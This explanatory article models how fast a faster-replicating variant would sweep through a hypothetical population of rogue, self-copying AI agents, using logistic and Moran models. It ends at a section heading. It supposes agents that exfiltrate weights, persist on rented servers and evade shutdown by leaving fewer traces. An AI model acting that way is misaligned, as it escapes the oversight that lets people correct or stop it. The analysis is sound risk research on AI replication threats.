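# How long a faster-replicating variant takes to spread through a population of AI agents

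## Replicating agents, inherited differences and the selection coefficient

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as writing code or renting a server, with little human direction. Suppose that agents copied themselves outside human control, and that each copy kept the peculiarities of the agent it came from. Natural selection would then act on them much as it does on bacteria. A type that left more copies than its competitors would make up a growing fraction of the population and might eventually replace them. The standard estimate in population genetics, the study of how inherited types change in frequency, is that replacement takes roughly (2/s)·ln(N) generations, where s measures the faster type's advantage, N is the number of agents and ln is the natural logarithm. Biologists derived this estimate for genes, so applying it to software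 requires first deciding what a copy inherits and exactly what s measures.

Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between militaries would favour agents that spread themselves, by deception if necessary, over agents that put human interests first. There were no working examples of such agents when the concern was first raised. In Hendrycks's account, people do much of the selecting by adopting some products and dropping others, and one system imitating another counts as a form of inheritance. Sweep times are easiest to calculate in the narrower case where agents make the copies themselves. Hendrycks's observation that the pace of evolution depends on the number of generations, not years, and that software generations could be very short, applies to that case too.

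Researchers disagree about how close AI is to evolving in this way. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks that those who warn of it overstate how near it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Their argument is about how to act under uncertainty and doesn't settle how near the threat is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) adopt Müller et al.'s distinction between "breeder" settings, in which humans control which systems reproduce, and open "ecosystem" settings, but object that it will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. A rogue population would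 live in an ecosystem setting, but the arithmetic of its evolution would be the same in either, since a type's share depends on how many copies it leaves, regardless of who or what determines that number.

### What a copy inherits

RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests of autonomous replication, divides the task into four abilities: obtaining resources, exfiltrating a model's weights (secretly copying out the learned numbers that determine its behavior), starting a copy on other computers, and persisting there for a long time. The list is a reasonable guide to what a self-copying agent would have to do, although exfiltration is unnecessary if the model is already public or the agent rents it from a provider. To count as a member of the population, a copy must also be able to copy itself. This excludes a file of weights lying unused on a disk and a helper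 process that an agent starts for one task and then stops.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes an AI worm, a program that spreads between computers without human input and runs a language model on the machines it has broken into. Such a worm could carry the model's weights with it or download them again from a public hub. If it carries them, its copies inherit any changes made by further training, whereas a fresh download restores the original model. Differences between lineages can then persist only in what else the worm passes on, such as its code, its instructions or the address from which it downloads the model.

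Other agents would only need to copy a few text files. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular in early 2026, connects a language model to tools and lets it work through long tasks. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished by its text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, which hold its instructions, its character and some of its memory. Anyone can download the rest of the framework, and the model usually runs on the servers of a provider, which can withdraw it. To reproduce, the agent would upload its text files to another server and start the framework there. The copy inherits the text but not the model, and a mutation is a line of that text that someone or something has added, deleted or rewritten.

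These two kinds of inheritance differ greatly in size. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills a terabyte, which is 20 million times as much as the text files. A model with 9 billion parameters fills about 18 gigabytes. Over a slow home connection uploading 10 megabits per second, the text files would take a small fraction of a second, the smaller model four hours and the larger one more than nine days. Making a copy takes more than the transfer, but transfer time alone limits how fast a lineage can multiply if it has to send its weights over such a connection.

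### The conditions for selection

Selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal copying. Hendrycks takes these conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin and applies them to AI under the names variation, retention and differential fitness. If every agent runs on identical files, there are no inherited differences for selection to act on. If an agent discovers a cheap source of servers but stores the discovery somewhere its copies can't access, the advantage is lost when that agent stops running. A difference that is copied faithfully but doesn't affect the number of copies, such as a preference for British spelling, can become common only by luck or by being inherited along with a difference that does.

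Population geneticists call the established type the resident and the new type the variant. Imagine residents that earn money from online work and spend 20% of it on starting copies. A variant whose instruction file sets the figure at 22% will start 10% more copies if nothing else changes. Another variant might gain by leaving fewer traces, which makes it harder to find. If hosting companies shut down 20 of every 100 residents before they can reproduce, but only 12 of every 100 variants, then 88 of every 100 variants copy themselves, compared with 80 of every 100 residents, which is again 10% more. Either variant can spread without aiming to take over.

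Inheritance is the most doubtful condition for AI. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) observes that mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, while an advanced AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore models AI evolution as a one-way walk through a branching tree of possible programs. In this model, average fitness (the rate at which programs reproduce) can fall as well as rise. Harris recovers the familiar result, that fitness converges on the highest reachable value, if fitness has an upper bound and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself.

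A sweep calculation requires that copies always or nearly always inherit the variant for as long as it is spreading. This condition is easier to meet because the variant can be a single trait rather than a whole program. Harris defines a trait as a property that each program either has or lacks, and tracks the fraction of the population that has it. For example, an agent's memory file can change every day, but if the line that sets its copying budget stays the same, its copies still inherit the trait "spends 22% on copies". If agents rewrite that line as readily as everything else, the variant disappears before it can spread, and no value of s describes it.

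### The selection coefficient

The selection coefficient, s, is the variant's proportional advantage in copies left per generation. If 100 residents leave 100 copies and 100 variants leave 110, then

s = 110/100 − 1 = 0.1.

In general, the variant leaves 1 + s copies for each copy the resident leaves. The variant with the larger copying budget and the variant that evades shutdown both have an s of 0.1, so the calculation is the same for both. Some textbooks instead measure the disadvantage of the less fit type, which gives 1 − 100/110, or about 0.09, for the same counts. The difference between the two measures is small here but grows with the variant's advantage.

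The selection coefficient s measures the net effect of a variant's differences. An agent that spends more on copying has less in reserve to pay for its own hosting. If the smaller reserve made an extra one in twenty of the variant's copies lose their hosting before they could reproduce, the variant would leave 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 copies for each of the resident's, and s would fall to 0.045. Faulty copies also reduce s. If a variant made 110 copies for every 100 of the resident's but one in ten did not work, it would leave 99 working copies, giving an s of −0.01, and would slowly disappear. Harris describes a similar effect in biology, "survival of the flattest", in which the fastest-reproducing type loses to a slower one because mutation damages more of its offspring. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect.

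Because s is a ratio, it does not depend on whether the population is growing. If residents leave 50 copies per 100 agents and variants leave 55, s is still 0.1, although both types are shrinking in number. The variant's share of the population, written x, rises in either case. In the first count, the variant began with 100 agents out of 200, a share of 50%, and ended with 110 out of 210, or 52.4%. If there were servers for only 200 agents and the surplus died off at random, about 105 variants and 95 residents would remain, so the residents would decline even though they copied themselves as much as before.

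A generation is the average time it takes an agent's copies to replace it. For a bacterium, that is the time between divisions. For an AI agent, it would include earning or stealing the resources to run a copy, finding a machine, moving the files and getting the new agent to work. Since s is an advantage per generation, converting the length of a sweep into calendar time requires the length of a generation. A hundred generations last about four days if each takes an hour, and nearly two years if each takes a week. If a variant gains its advantage by copying itself sooner, its generation is shorter than the resident's. Copies of both types must then be counted over the same period, and the natural choice is the resident's generation.

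The population size, N, is the number of agents alive at one time that can each make copies. A variant that begins as a single agent has a share of 1/N. Its rise from rarity to nearly the whole population is called a sweep, and the variant reaches fixation if the last resident disappears. Calculations that ignore chance produce a smooth curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it, so they usually stop at near-fixation, when one resident is left. With 10,000 agents, a sweep to near-fixation runs from a share of 0.01% to 99.99%. This standard is strict, since a variant with 99% of the population would already dominate it for most practical purposes and would reach that share sooner.

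### Copying without a partner

Many textbook formulas contain factors of two that do not apply to AI agents. Humans, like most animals, have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random to each child. A population of N people therefore holds 2N copies of a gene, and a new mutation starts with a share of 1/(2N). Another factor of two can come from the definition of s, because a person with one copy of a favoured gene may gain only half as much as a person with two. If s measures the advantage of having two copies, the gene's early spread then depends on s/2, and the estimated time doubles.

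None of this arises when the parent copies itself whole. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers AI devices that people might one day pass on to their children, and contrasts the Mendelian reproduction of the humans with that of the devices, which requires only that algorithms move from one device to another. Agents of this kind can be treated like bacteria. Each is a single carrier of whatever it inherits, a new variant starts at a frequency of 1/N, and s is the advantage of one agent over another. For 10,000 individuals, replacing ln(2N) with ln(N) makes little difference, changing 9.9 to 9.2, but confusing the two definitions of s would change the answer by a factor of two. The 2 in (2/s)·ln(N) remains because the spread has two halves, from one agent to half the population and from half to nearly all.

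The comparison with bacteria covers only traits passed from parent to copy. Bacteria sometimes pick up genes from one another, and agents built from text files could do something similar if one copied a useful paragraph from another's instructions. A trait could then spread faster than its carriers multiply. Harris also leaves communication between AIs out of the model and lists this as a limitation.

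The calculation requires a value for s, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no published measurement of a rogue population of this kind. The available evidence consists of laboratory work, including a prototype worm that copied model weights across a cluster of processors, and Zhou and Freeman's estimate that small models may be months away from replicating on cheap household devices. Calculating a sweep time for AI agents therefore means assuming a value for s, such as 0.01 or 0.1. Measuring s would require counting both types at least twice, a known number of generations apart, and agents that survive by staying hidden would be difficult to count even once.

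## The deterministic calculation of sweep time

Given values for s and N, even assumed ones, the length of a sweep follows from the definition of s. Suppose there are 10 variants and 990 residents, and s is 0.1. If each resident leaves one copy, the number of variants grows to 11 after one generation, 12.1 after two and 13.3 after three, while the number of residents stays at 990. The ratio of variants to residents, called the odds, grows by a factor of 1 + s every generation, whatever the variant's share.

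This kind of calculation is deterministic. It assumes that every agent leaves exactly the average number of copies for its type, so the same starting numbers always give the same result. Fractions such as 12.1 agents cause no problem in a large group, but they are harder to justify when the variant is a single agent, which in reality leaves a whole number of copies and may well leave none.

### The logistic equation

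The share of the population, x, follows a less simple rule than the odds. In one generation the variants multiply by 1 + s relative to the residents, and the population as a whole multiplies by 1 + s·x. The new share is therefore x(1 + s)/(1 + s·x), and the gain is

Δx = s·x·(1 − x)/(1 + s·x).

With s = 0.1, one generation raises a variant's share of the population from 1% to 1.1%, from 50% to 52.4%, or from 99% to 99.09%. Gains are small at the start because few agents have the advantage, and small at the end because few residents are left to displace.

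When s is small, the denominator is close to 1. Dropping it, and letting the share change smoothly instead of in steps, gives the logistic equation:

dx/dt = s·x·(1 − x).

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the share rises per generation. The equation is easiest to solve by switching from the share to the log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), which is negative when the variant is in the minority, zero at 50% and positive when it is in the majority. The rate of change of the log-odds is

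(1/x + 1/(1 − x))·dx/dt = (dx/dt)/(x·(1 − x)) = s.

The log-odds therefore rise by s in every generation, at 1%, at 50% and at 99% alike. On a graph of log-odds against time, the sweep is a straight line with slope s. Converting back to shares turns the line into an S-shaped curve:

x(t) = x₀/(x₀ + (1 − x₀)·e^(−s·t)),

where x₀ is the share at the start and t is the number of generations since then.

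### From one agent to all but one

A full sweep runs from a share of 1/N to near-fixation at 1 − 1/N. Since the share rises at the rate s·x·(1 − x), crossing a small interval dx takes dx/(s·x·(1 − x)) generations. Adding up these times from 1/N to 1 − 1/N gives the length of the sweep. The sum is the total change in log-odds divided by s. At the start the odds are 1 to N − 1, so the log-odds are −ln(N − 1); at the end they are +ln(N − 1). Therefore

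T = (2/s)·ln(N − 1).

The difference between ln(N − 1) and ln(N) is negligible for any population of interest (about 0.001 for a thousand agents), so the standard estimate of sweep time is (2/s)·ln(N).

The sweep time includes a factor of 2 because the change in log-odds has two equal parts. In a population of constant size, the variant takes ln(N − 1)/s generations to grow from one agent to half the population, and the residents take just as long to shrink from half the population to one agent. *Logarithmic Scaling of Selective Sweep Curves* (Boenkost, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) plots the numbers of both types on a logarithmic scale. For a fixed s and a very large population, the variant's line climbs steadily to the top, and then the residents' line descends steadily to the bottom over an equal time. The paper also gives 2·ln(N)/s as the duration in this limit, and replaces ln(N) with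 ln(sN) when s is small, to allow for chance.

Once the variant is in the majority, replacing the remaining residents takes as long as its whole rise to that point, because its advantage is only that it leaves more copies, and the residents keep copying themselves. With s = 0.1 and a constant population, the residents lose about a tenth of their number per generation once they are rare. Reducing 10,000 of them to one at that rate takes 92 generations.

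### A million agents and a 10% advantage

In a population of 1,000,000 agents, the log-odds of a variant with s = 0.1 rise by 0.1 per generation. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the log-odds take 276 generations to rise from −13.8 to +13.8.

| Variant's share | Number of variants | Log-odds | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 | −13.8 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | −6.9 | 69 |
| 1% | 10,000 | −4.6 | 92 |
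| 10% | 100,000 | −2.2 | 116 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 0 | 138 |
| 90% | 900,000 | 2.2 | 160 |
| 99% | 990,000 | 4.6 | 184 |
| 99.9% | 999,000 | 6.9 | 207 |
| All but one agent | 999,999 | 13.8 | 276 |

The variant remains below 1% for the first 92 generations, a third of the sweep. A random sample of 100 agents would contain about one variant agent on average near the end of that period, and usually none earlier. The spread then appears abrupt because the variant's share rises from 10% to 90% in 44 generations, less than a sixth of the total, even though s stays constant.

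The last third, from 99% to near-fixation, matters only to someone who cares about the final 10,000 residents. Stopping the clock at 99% shortens the answer from 276 generations to 184. More generally, the time from one agent to a share of 1 − δ is

(1/s)·[ln(N − 1) + ln((1 − δ)/δ)],

where δ is the fraction of residents that remains. *Interference of Competing Beneficial Mutations on Recombining Chromosomes* (2026) adopts an end point of this kind, counting a type as fixed once its share reaches 1 − δ for some small δ. Two published "fixation times" may therefore differ only because their authors stopped counting at different points.

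The sweep divides into equal thirds only with a million agents. Going from 1% to 99% takes 9.19/s generations, or 92 when s is 0.1, regardless of population size. N determines the length of the stages before and after. At the same s, the variant is below 1% for a quarter of a 184-generation sweep with 10,000 agents, and for 39% of a 414-generation sweep with a billion. A larger population thus gives the variant more time to spread unnoticed but doesn't slow the visible part of the takeover.

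### Sensitivity to the advantage and the population size

The selection coefficient, s, has by far the greater effect on sweep time. Halving s from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the sweep from 276 generations to 553, and an s of 0.01 lengthens it to 2,763. The time to reach each milestone in the table changes by the same factor, because it equals a fixed change in log-odds divided by s.

Doubling the number of agents adds only 2·ln(2)/s, or 1.39/s, generations to the sweep. In the example, where s is 0.1, that is 14 generations, which takes the total from 276 to 290. The larger population requires one more doubling of the variant while it is rare and one more halving of the residents near the end, and each takes about seven generations. Doubling the length of the sweep would require squaring the population, from a million agents to a trillion. A sweep through a thousand agents takes 138 generations,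 half as long as a sweep through a million.

The weak effect of population size on sweep time is useful for estimates about rogue AI, since agents in hiding would be hard to count. Guessing a million agents when there were ten million would underestimate the sweep time by 46 generations, or about a seventh of its true length. A tenfold error in the advantage s would make the answer wrong by a factor of ten, so a precise census would be of little help without a good measurement of s.

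### The history of the formula

Biologists had most of this mathematics by the 1920s, though they didn't at first write it in terms of N. The blogger senecio7 (2020), in *fixation time*, notes on an article by the geneticist Brian Charlesworth, credits R. A. Fisher with an exact formula for a favoured gene's frequency after any number of generations. The formula covers sexual organisms in the special case where the fitness of individuals with one copy of the gene is the geometric mean of the fitness of those with none and those with two. Each copy then multiplies its carrier's fitness by the same factor, so the gene's odds grow as they would in asexual organisms.

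Haldane's *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection* (1924) treated the asexual case as the simplest form of selection. This case covers organisms that do not reproduce sexually and species that do not cross but compete for the same means of support. Lineages of agents competing for the same servers would fit either description. Haldane showed that the ratio of the two types grows by a constant factor each generation, and derived the logistic curve as an approximation for slow selection. The curve is symmetrical about its midpoint, and the time for any given change is inversely proportional to the strength of selection. For an advantage of one in a thousand, Haldane calculated that the favoured type would need 9,184 generations to go from 1% to 99%. The logistic formula gives 9,190.

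The same advantage takes longer to spread a trait through a sexual population. Haldane calculated that a trait determined by a single dominant gene would take 16,582 generations to rise from 1% to 99% under random mating. Dominant types spread slowly when they are common, and recessive types when they are rare. Agents that copy themselves whole avoid both delays, so figures for animals would overstate the time they need at the same advantage per generation.

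Haldane also ran the calculation in reverse, to infer the strength of selection from the speed of a sweep. A dark form of the peppered moth first appeared in Manchester in 1848 and had replaced the light form there by about 1900. Haldane assumed that the dark moths rose from no more than 1% to at least 99% in 50 annual generations, and concluded that at least three of them must have survived for every two light ones. He recalled in *A Defense of Beanbag Genetics* (1964) that few or no biologists accepted so large an advantage at the time. The biologist Bernard Kettlewell later found evidence that the dark moths were at least twice as fit in one smoke-blackened wood. If the moths had reproduced by copying themselves whole, an advantage of about 20% would have been enough, since the log-odds would have had to rise by 9.19 in 50 generations.

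In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, Fisher (1930) compared the effects of selection and mutation. If one individual in 100,000 mutated in a given direction each generation, mutation alone would need about 100,000 generations to alter a species appreciably, whereas a selective advantage of 1% would greatly modify it in 100. The 100-generation figure holds for a variant that is already fairly common. A hundred generations at s = 0.01 add 1 to the log-odds, enough to take a variant from 50% to 73% or from 10% to 23%. In the same time, a variant that began as one agent in a million would grow to fewer than three agents. Fisher's figure is consistent with the 2,763 generations needed for a full sweep because it covers only part of the sweep.

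Haldane's calculation from 1% to 99% does not depend on the population size, N. N enters when the calculation starts from a single mutant, as it did in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene* (Maynard Smith and Haigh, 1974). *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome* (Charlesworth, 2008) says that Maynard Smith and Haigh wanted to explain why abundant species have little more genetic variation than rare ones. They proposed that a spreading gene carries along nearby variants on the same chromosome and so removes the alternatives. They set the starting frequency at 1/(2N). For a dominant gene, their integral became infinite if continued to a frequency of 1, so they stopped at 1 − 1/(2N), the symmetrical end point that later authors also used.

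Hitch-hiking is unusually strong in populations whose members copy themselves whole. In sexual species, the reshuffling of chromosomes limits it to nearby genes. When an agent copies all its files, a sweep by a variant that is better at renting servers would also spread the founder's writing style, its mistakes and any goals stored in those files. Those traits could go from one agent in a million to nearly all agents in the same 276 generations without contributing to s.

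In *Approximating Selective Sweeps*, Durrett and Schweinsberg (2004) solve the logistic equation between those end points and obtain an explicit formula for the duration, (2/s)·ln(2N − 1). They derive it to test the logistic model against simulations that include chance, and find that the model can be substantially wrong about the ancestry of neighbouring genes. In *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*, Charlesworth (2020) attributes the inaccuracy of the early formulas to frequencies close to zero or one, where random events matter most, and adds estimates of the time a variant spends at those frequencies.

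### Versions with 2N or another definition of s

Much of the disagreement between published formulas comes from what their symbols stand for. In Durrett and Schweinsberg's formula, 2N is the number of chromosomes, two for each individual. Replacing 2N with N, the number of agents, turns (2/s)·ln(2N − 1) into (2/s)·ln(N − 1). Both expressions come from the same logistic equation.

The definition of s can make a bigger difference. In one of their models, Maynard Smith and Haigh give individuals with no copy, one copy and two copies of the favoured gene relative fitnesses of 1, 1 + s/2 and 1 + s. The gene then spreads at a rate of roughly (s/2)·x·(1 − x), and the sweep takes about (4/s)·ln(2N) generations. With s = 0.1 and a million individuals, the sweep takes 580 generations, about twice as long as for agents, because each copy of the gene gives an advantage of only about 5%. A variant agent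 with a 5% advantage would take nearly as long to spread.

Haldane measured selection by k, the disadvantage of the weaker type, which makes the odds grow by a factor of 1/(1 − k) per generation. An advantage of s = 0.1 is equivalent to k = 0.091, and (2/k)·ln(N) then gives 304 generations, compared with 276 from (2/s)·ln(N). Neither figure is exact if all agents copy themselves at the same time, because both formulas treat growth as continuous. Multiplying the odds by 1.1 once per generation takes 290 generations to reach near-fixation, which is also the result of replacing s with ln(1 + s) in the formula. For an advantage of 1%, the three results differ by no more than about 1%.

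### The assumptions behind the estimate

In 1964 Haldane listed the simplifications behind the equations of the 1920s. Several concern mating and dominance and do not apply to agents, but the rest do. Haldane assumed an infinite population, in which the variant's share in each generation is exactly the calculated one. In a finite population most new variants, even favourable ones, disappear by chance, and Maynard Smith and Haigh warned that those that succeed tend to rise faster than the deterministic curve at both ends of the sweep. The figure of 276 generations therefore applies only if the variant survives its first few generations.

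Haldane also assumed separate generations, with every parent gone before its offspring reproduce. Agents would copy themselves at different times and might keep running long after their copies had started copying themselves. A continuous-time equation can handle this, but only if s and t are expressed using the same unit of time.

Haldane's model also excluded mutation. For agents, this means the change that defines the variant arises once, every copy of the variant inherits it, and no resident acquires it independently. Nor does a third type with an even larger advantage appear during the 276 generations.

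The calculation assumes that the strength of selection, s, is constant. Haldane noted that the mathematics is much harder when selection is variable from year to year and place to place, "as it always is" in nature. For agents, s might fall as the variant spread. If hosting companies searched only for traces left by the most common type, a variant that left different traces would have an advantage while it was rare, but would lose it once the companies began to look for that variant too. The log-odds would then no longer rise in a straight line, and the sweep could stall with both types still present.

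The calculation also holds only if all agents compete with one another. Haldane's 1924 paper illustrates why with three litters of 20 embryos, each with room for only 10 survivors. One litter is all strong, one is all weak, and one is half of each. In direct competition, strong embryos are 50% more likely to survive. Selection operates only in the mixed litter, so 16 strong and 14 weak embryos survive in total. If all 60 had competed freely for the 30 places, 18 strong and 12 weak embryos would have survived. Agents that copy themselves whole produce no mixed litters, apart from rare mutations. If each lineage had a fixed allotment of servers and its copies competed only among themselves for space, a faster-copying variant would fill its allotment sooner and then stop increasing its share of the population.

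## How chance changes the sweep time

By chance, some agents copy themselves before being shut down and others don't, so each type's share changes from one generation to the next even when neither type has an advantage. Population geneticists call this random change drift. Drift eliminates most new variants while they are rare, including most of those that replicate faster. It also shortens the sweeps that succeed, by about a sixth in the example of a million agents and s = 0.1, and by more when the advantage is smaller.

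### Why most favoured variants die out

The Moran model, introduced in 1958, suits agents that copy themselves at different times. At each step, one agent copies itself and one randomly chosen agent shuts down, so the population stays at N. Each variant agent is 1 + s times as likely as each resident to be the one that copies itself. A generation is N steps, which is the average lifespan of an agent.

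The number of variants rises when a variant copies itself and a resident shuts down, and falls when a resident copies itself and a variant shuts down. A rise is 1 + s times as likely as a fall, whatever the variant's share. With s = 0.1, the odds are 11 to 10, so a single variant has a 10 in 21 (48%) chance of shutting down before it copies itself.

The probability that the variant eventually dies out, q, follows from looking at that first event. The lone variant shuts down with probability 1/(2 + s). Otherwise it copies itself, and there are two variants. While they are rare their lineages hardly affect each other, so the chance that both die out is q². Therefore

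q = 1/(2 + s) + q²·(1 + s)/(2 + s).

The solutions are q = 1, which applies only to variants without an advantage, and q = 1/(1 + s). The probability of success is what remains:

1 − q = s/(1 + s).

A variant with s = 0.1 has a 9.1% chance of taking over. On average, about 11 such variants would have to arise before one succeeded, and the wait for them is in addition to the sweep time. For s = 0.01, the chance of success is 1%.

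Most variants that die out do so early. With an advantage of s = 0.1, a standard formula that Boenkost and colleagues use in their 2026 paper on sweep curves implies that 51% of variants are still present after one generation, 14% after ten and just over 9% after 50. Nearly all of those that last 50 generations go on to take over. A variant carried by k agents dies out with probability 1/(1 + s)^k, which is 39% for 10 agents, 15% for 20 and less than 1% for 50. A variant is established once enough agents carry it that chance is unlikely to eliminate it, which takes a few dozen agents when s = 0.1.

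The older Wright–Fisher model replaces the whole population at once. Each of the N new agents has a parent chosen at random from the previous generation, and a variant is 1 + s times as likely as a resident to be chosen. The success probability for small s is about 2s, twice the Moran value. At s = 0.1 this approximation gives 20%, slightly above the 17.6% from the full calculation for a large population.

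The two models give different success probabilities because copying is more uneven in the Moran model, where some agents last long enough to copy themselves several times and others shut down immediately. Fisher, Haldane and Sewall Wright worked out the early theory between 1922 and 1931 by treating a rare variant as a family tree whose members reproduce independently. Haldane's formula gives the general success probability as about 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of copies an agent leaves per generation. This variance is about 1 in the Wright–Fisher model and 2 in the Moran model.

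In *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2020) proved the formula for a broad class of copying rules, provided that s shrinks more slowly than 1/√N as the population grows. Their 2019 companion paper covers weaker selection, down to advantages still much larger than 1/N. Both papers exclude rules under which one agent's copies can make up a large part of the next generation.

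Copying by rogue agents could be very uneven. Most agents might never find a second server, while a few break into large clusters and start dozens of copies each. If the variance in copies per agent were 10, a variant with a 10% advantage would succeed in spreading only about 2% of the time. Its average advantage would be unchanged, but most agents carrying it would leave no copies.

### The head start of successful variants

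A variant that stays at one or two agents for long will probably die out, so most variants that survive multiplied quickly at the beginning. Barton (1998), in *The effect of hitch-hiking on neutral genealogies*, showed how much this early growth affects the timing of a sweep. In the Moran model with s = 0.1, the average size after ten generations is 2.7 agents across all variants, counting extinct ones as zero, but 26 agents across those that will eventually take over.

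The same effect appears in the odds that each change in a variant's numbers is an increase. To simulate only successful sweeps, Eriksson, Fernström and colleagues (2007), in *An accurate model for genetic hitch-hiking*, calculated how a variant's numbers change given that it will succeed. A successful variant with one agent can only increase. If the advantage is small, a successful variant with two agents goes to three 75% of the time and back to one 25% of the time. With ten agents, the next change is an increase 55% of the time, whereas the advantage alone would make it barely more than 50%.

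The size of the head start follows from an observation in Schweinsberg and Durrett's *Random partitions approximating the coalescence of lineages during a selective sweep*: early in a successful sweep, only about a fraction s of the living copies of the variant will have descendants that last. The number of these lasting lines starts at one and grows at the rate s. With s = 0.1, there are about ten living copies for every lasting line, so the total is roughly 10·e^(s·t) instead of e^(s·t).

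A successful variant therefore soon grows as if it had started with 1/s agents. Growing from there to the size of the whole population takes ln(sN)/s generations, compared with ln(N)/s in the deterministic calculation. At s = 0.1, that is 23 generations shorter. Barton gives the starting number as 1/(2s) because that calculation uses the Wright–Fisher model, in which twice as many variants succeed.

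Uneven copying would make successful sweeps rarer but shorter. A variant that survives spreads as if it had started from a number of agents equal to the inverse of its chance of success. If the number of copies per agent had a variance of 10, that starting number would be about 50.

The head start also affects estimates of when a variant arose. An investigator who measured the variant's share several times could fit a straight line to its log-odds and extend the line back to a single agent. As Barton noted, the variant on average arose more recently than the line's starting point. With s = 0.1, the line would put the origin about 17 generations too early. The error is less than 23 generations because a few very lucky variants raise the average size of the successful ones.

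### The five phases of a sweep

Barton divided a sweep into four phases: a random start, steady growth while the variant is rare, rapid passage through intermediate shares, and elimination of the residents. Boenkost and colleagues split the elimination into two phases, so the end of the sweep mirrors the beginning. They place the boundaries at ln(N)/s agents and at shares of 1/√ln(N) and 1 − 1/√ln(N). For a million agents and s = 0.1, these are 138 agents, 27% and 73%.

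| Phase | What happens | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The variant rises erratically from one agent to 138 | 26 |
| 2 | It grows steadily to 27% of the population | 79 |
| 3 | It goes from 27% to 73% | 20 |
| 4 | The residents decline steadily to 138 agents | 79 |
| 5 | The last 138 residents die out | 26 |

The times in the table add up to (2/s)·ln(sN), or 230 generations. In Boenkost and colleagues' theorem, phases 1, 3 and 5 become a negligible part of the sweep as the population grows without limit. With a million agents, these three phases together still take 72 generations, almost a third of the total.

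Boenkost and colleagues use a logarithmic graph to show a simulated population of 250,000 in which the variant has an advantage of about 8%. In phase 1, the variant's line seems to jump suddenly to about 1/s agents. The residents' line drops to zero just as abruptly once about 1/s of them are left.

The sweep ends abruptly because random changes outweigh selection once only about 1/s residents are left. The residents have not been selected for bad luck in the way that successful variants were selected for good luck. While residents are common, random gains and losses nearly cancel out and their number follows the logistic curve. A small group with no disadvantage would tend to die out in about as many generations as it has members. The residents' disadvantage makes them disappear somewhat sooner, and once their number reaches zero it cannot recover.

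With s = 0.1, the logistic curve takes 23 generations to reduce ten residents to one. In the Moran model, all ten disappear in about 11 generations on average. Lineages on the logistic curve shrink without ever reaching zero, whereas real lineages of one or two agents often end in a single event.

The correction is larger for weaker advantages, because drift then controls the variant up to a larger number of agents. For a population of 1,000,000:

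| s | Chance of success (Moran) | (2/s)·ln(N) | (2/s)·ln(sN) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 276 | 230 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 2,763 | 1,842 | 33% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 27,631 | 13,816 | 50% |

Half of the correction comes from the beginning of the sweep and half from the end. If the sweep is timed until the variant reaches 99%, only the first half applies. At s = 0.1, that reduces the deterministic estimate from 184 generations to 161.

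For a fixed s, the correction becomes a smaller fraction of the total as the population grows, but very slowly. With s = 0.1, the population would need 10^100 agents before the two formulas agreed to within 1%.

### Simulated sweeps and the spread between them

Eriksson and colleagues tested the logistic curve against simulations of the Moran model. One comparison used 10,000 individuals with two copies of the gene each, equivalent to 20,000 agents, and s = 0.01. In their version of the model, selection blocks a fraction s of the events in which a resident would replace a variant. They plotted four successful sweeps and concluded that the logistic curve was a poor approximation. A curve built from the average time that successful variants spend at each size fitted much better.

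The logistic equation gives 1,981 generations for a sweep in this population. Eriksson and colleagues derived a more accurate average which, with N counted in agents, is

(2/s)·[ln(sN) + 0.577].

This gives 1,175 generations, so the logistic figure is too long by more than two thirds. The number 0.577 is Euler's constant, which appears because the simpler formula uses the average size of a successful variant, while most successful variants are smaller than average and take longer to reach a given size. At s = 0.1 and a million agents, including the constant raises the expected duration from 230 generations to 242. The more accurate formula is worth using when s is well known, but a 10% uncertainty in s changes the result more than the constant does.

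Individual sweeps vary around this average, mainly because of what happens at the start and end of the sweep. Barton found that the ratio of a successful variant's early head start to the average head start is exponentially distributed. A variant can therefore easily be half or twice the average size when steady growth begins. At s = 0.1, a twofold difference in size shifts the end of the sweep by seven generations.

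*Fitness dependence of the fixation-time distribution for evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Hathcock and Strogatz, 2018) derives the distribution of complete sweep times. It compares the start and finish of a sweep to collecting a set of coupons by random draws, where the last few take a long time because most draws are duplicates. Near the finish, most new copies of the variant replace existing copies rather than the remaining residents. The start and finish each add a random delay that follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve in which long delays are more common than equally large speedups. A million simulated sweeps in a population of 5,000, with a 10% advantage, closely matched the predicted curve.

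If the two ends of the sweep vary equally, the standard deviation of the sweep time is about 1.8/s generations. For a million agents and s = 0.1, this is 18 generations, and about nine in ten successful sweeps would last between 215 and 275 generations. The uncorrected logistic estimate of 276 generations is possible for a single sweep but too long for a typical one. Eriksson and colleagues simulated a case with fewer agents and a smaller s, where the logistic estimate is more than four standard deviations above the average.

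A larger population makes sweeps only slightly more predictable. The standard deviation in generations stays the same, because the randomness arises while one of the types is rare, and the average grows only with the logarithm of N. Increasing the population from a million agents to a billion reduces the standard deviation from 7.5% of the average to just under 5%. Charlesworth also found that sweep times can vary substantially relative to their average even in very large populations. Measuring only until the variant reaches 99% of the population removes the random delay at the end and reduces the standard deviation at s = 0.1 to about 13 generations.

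### When the advantage is too small for the formula

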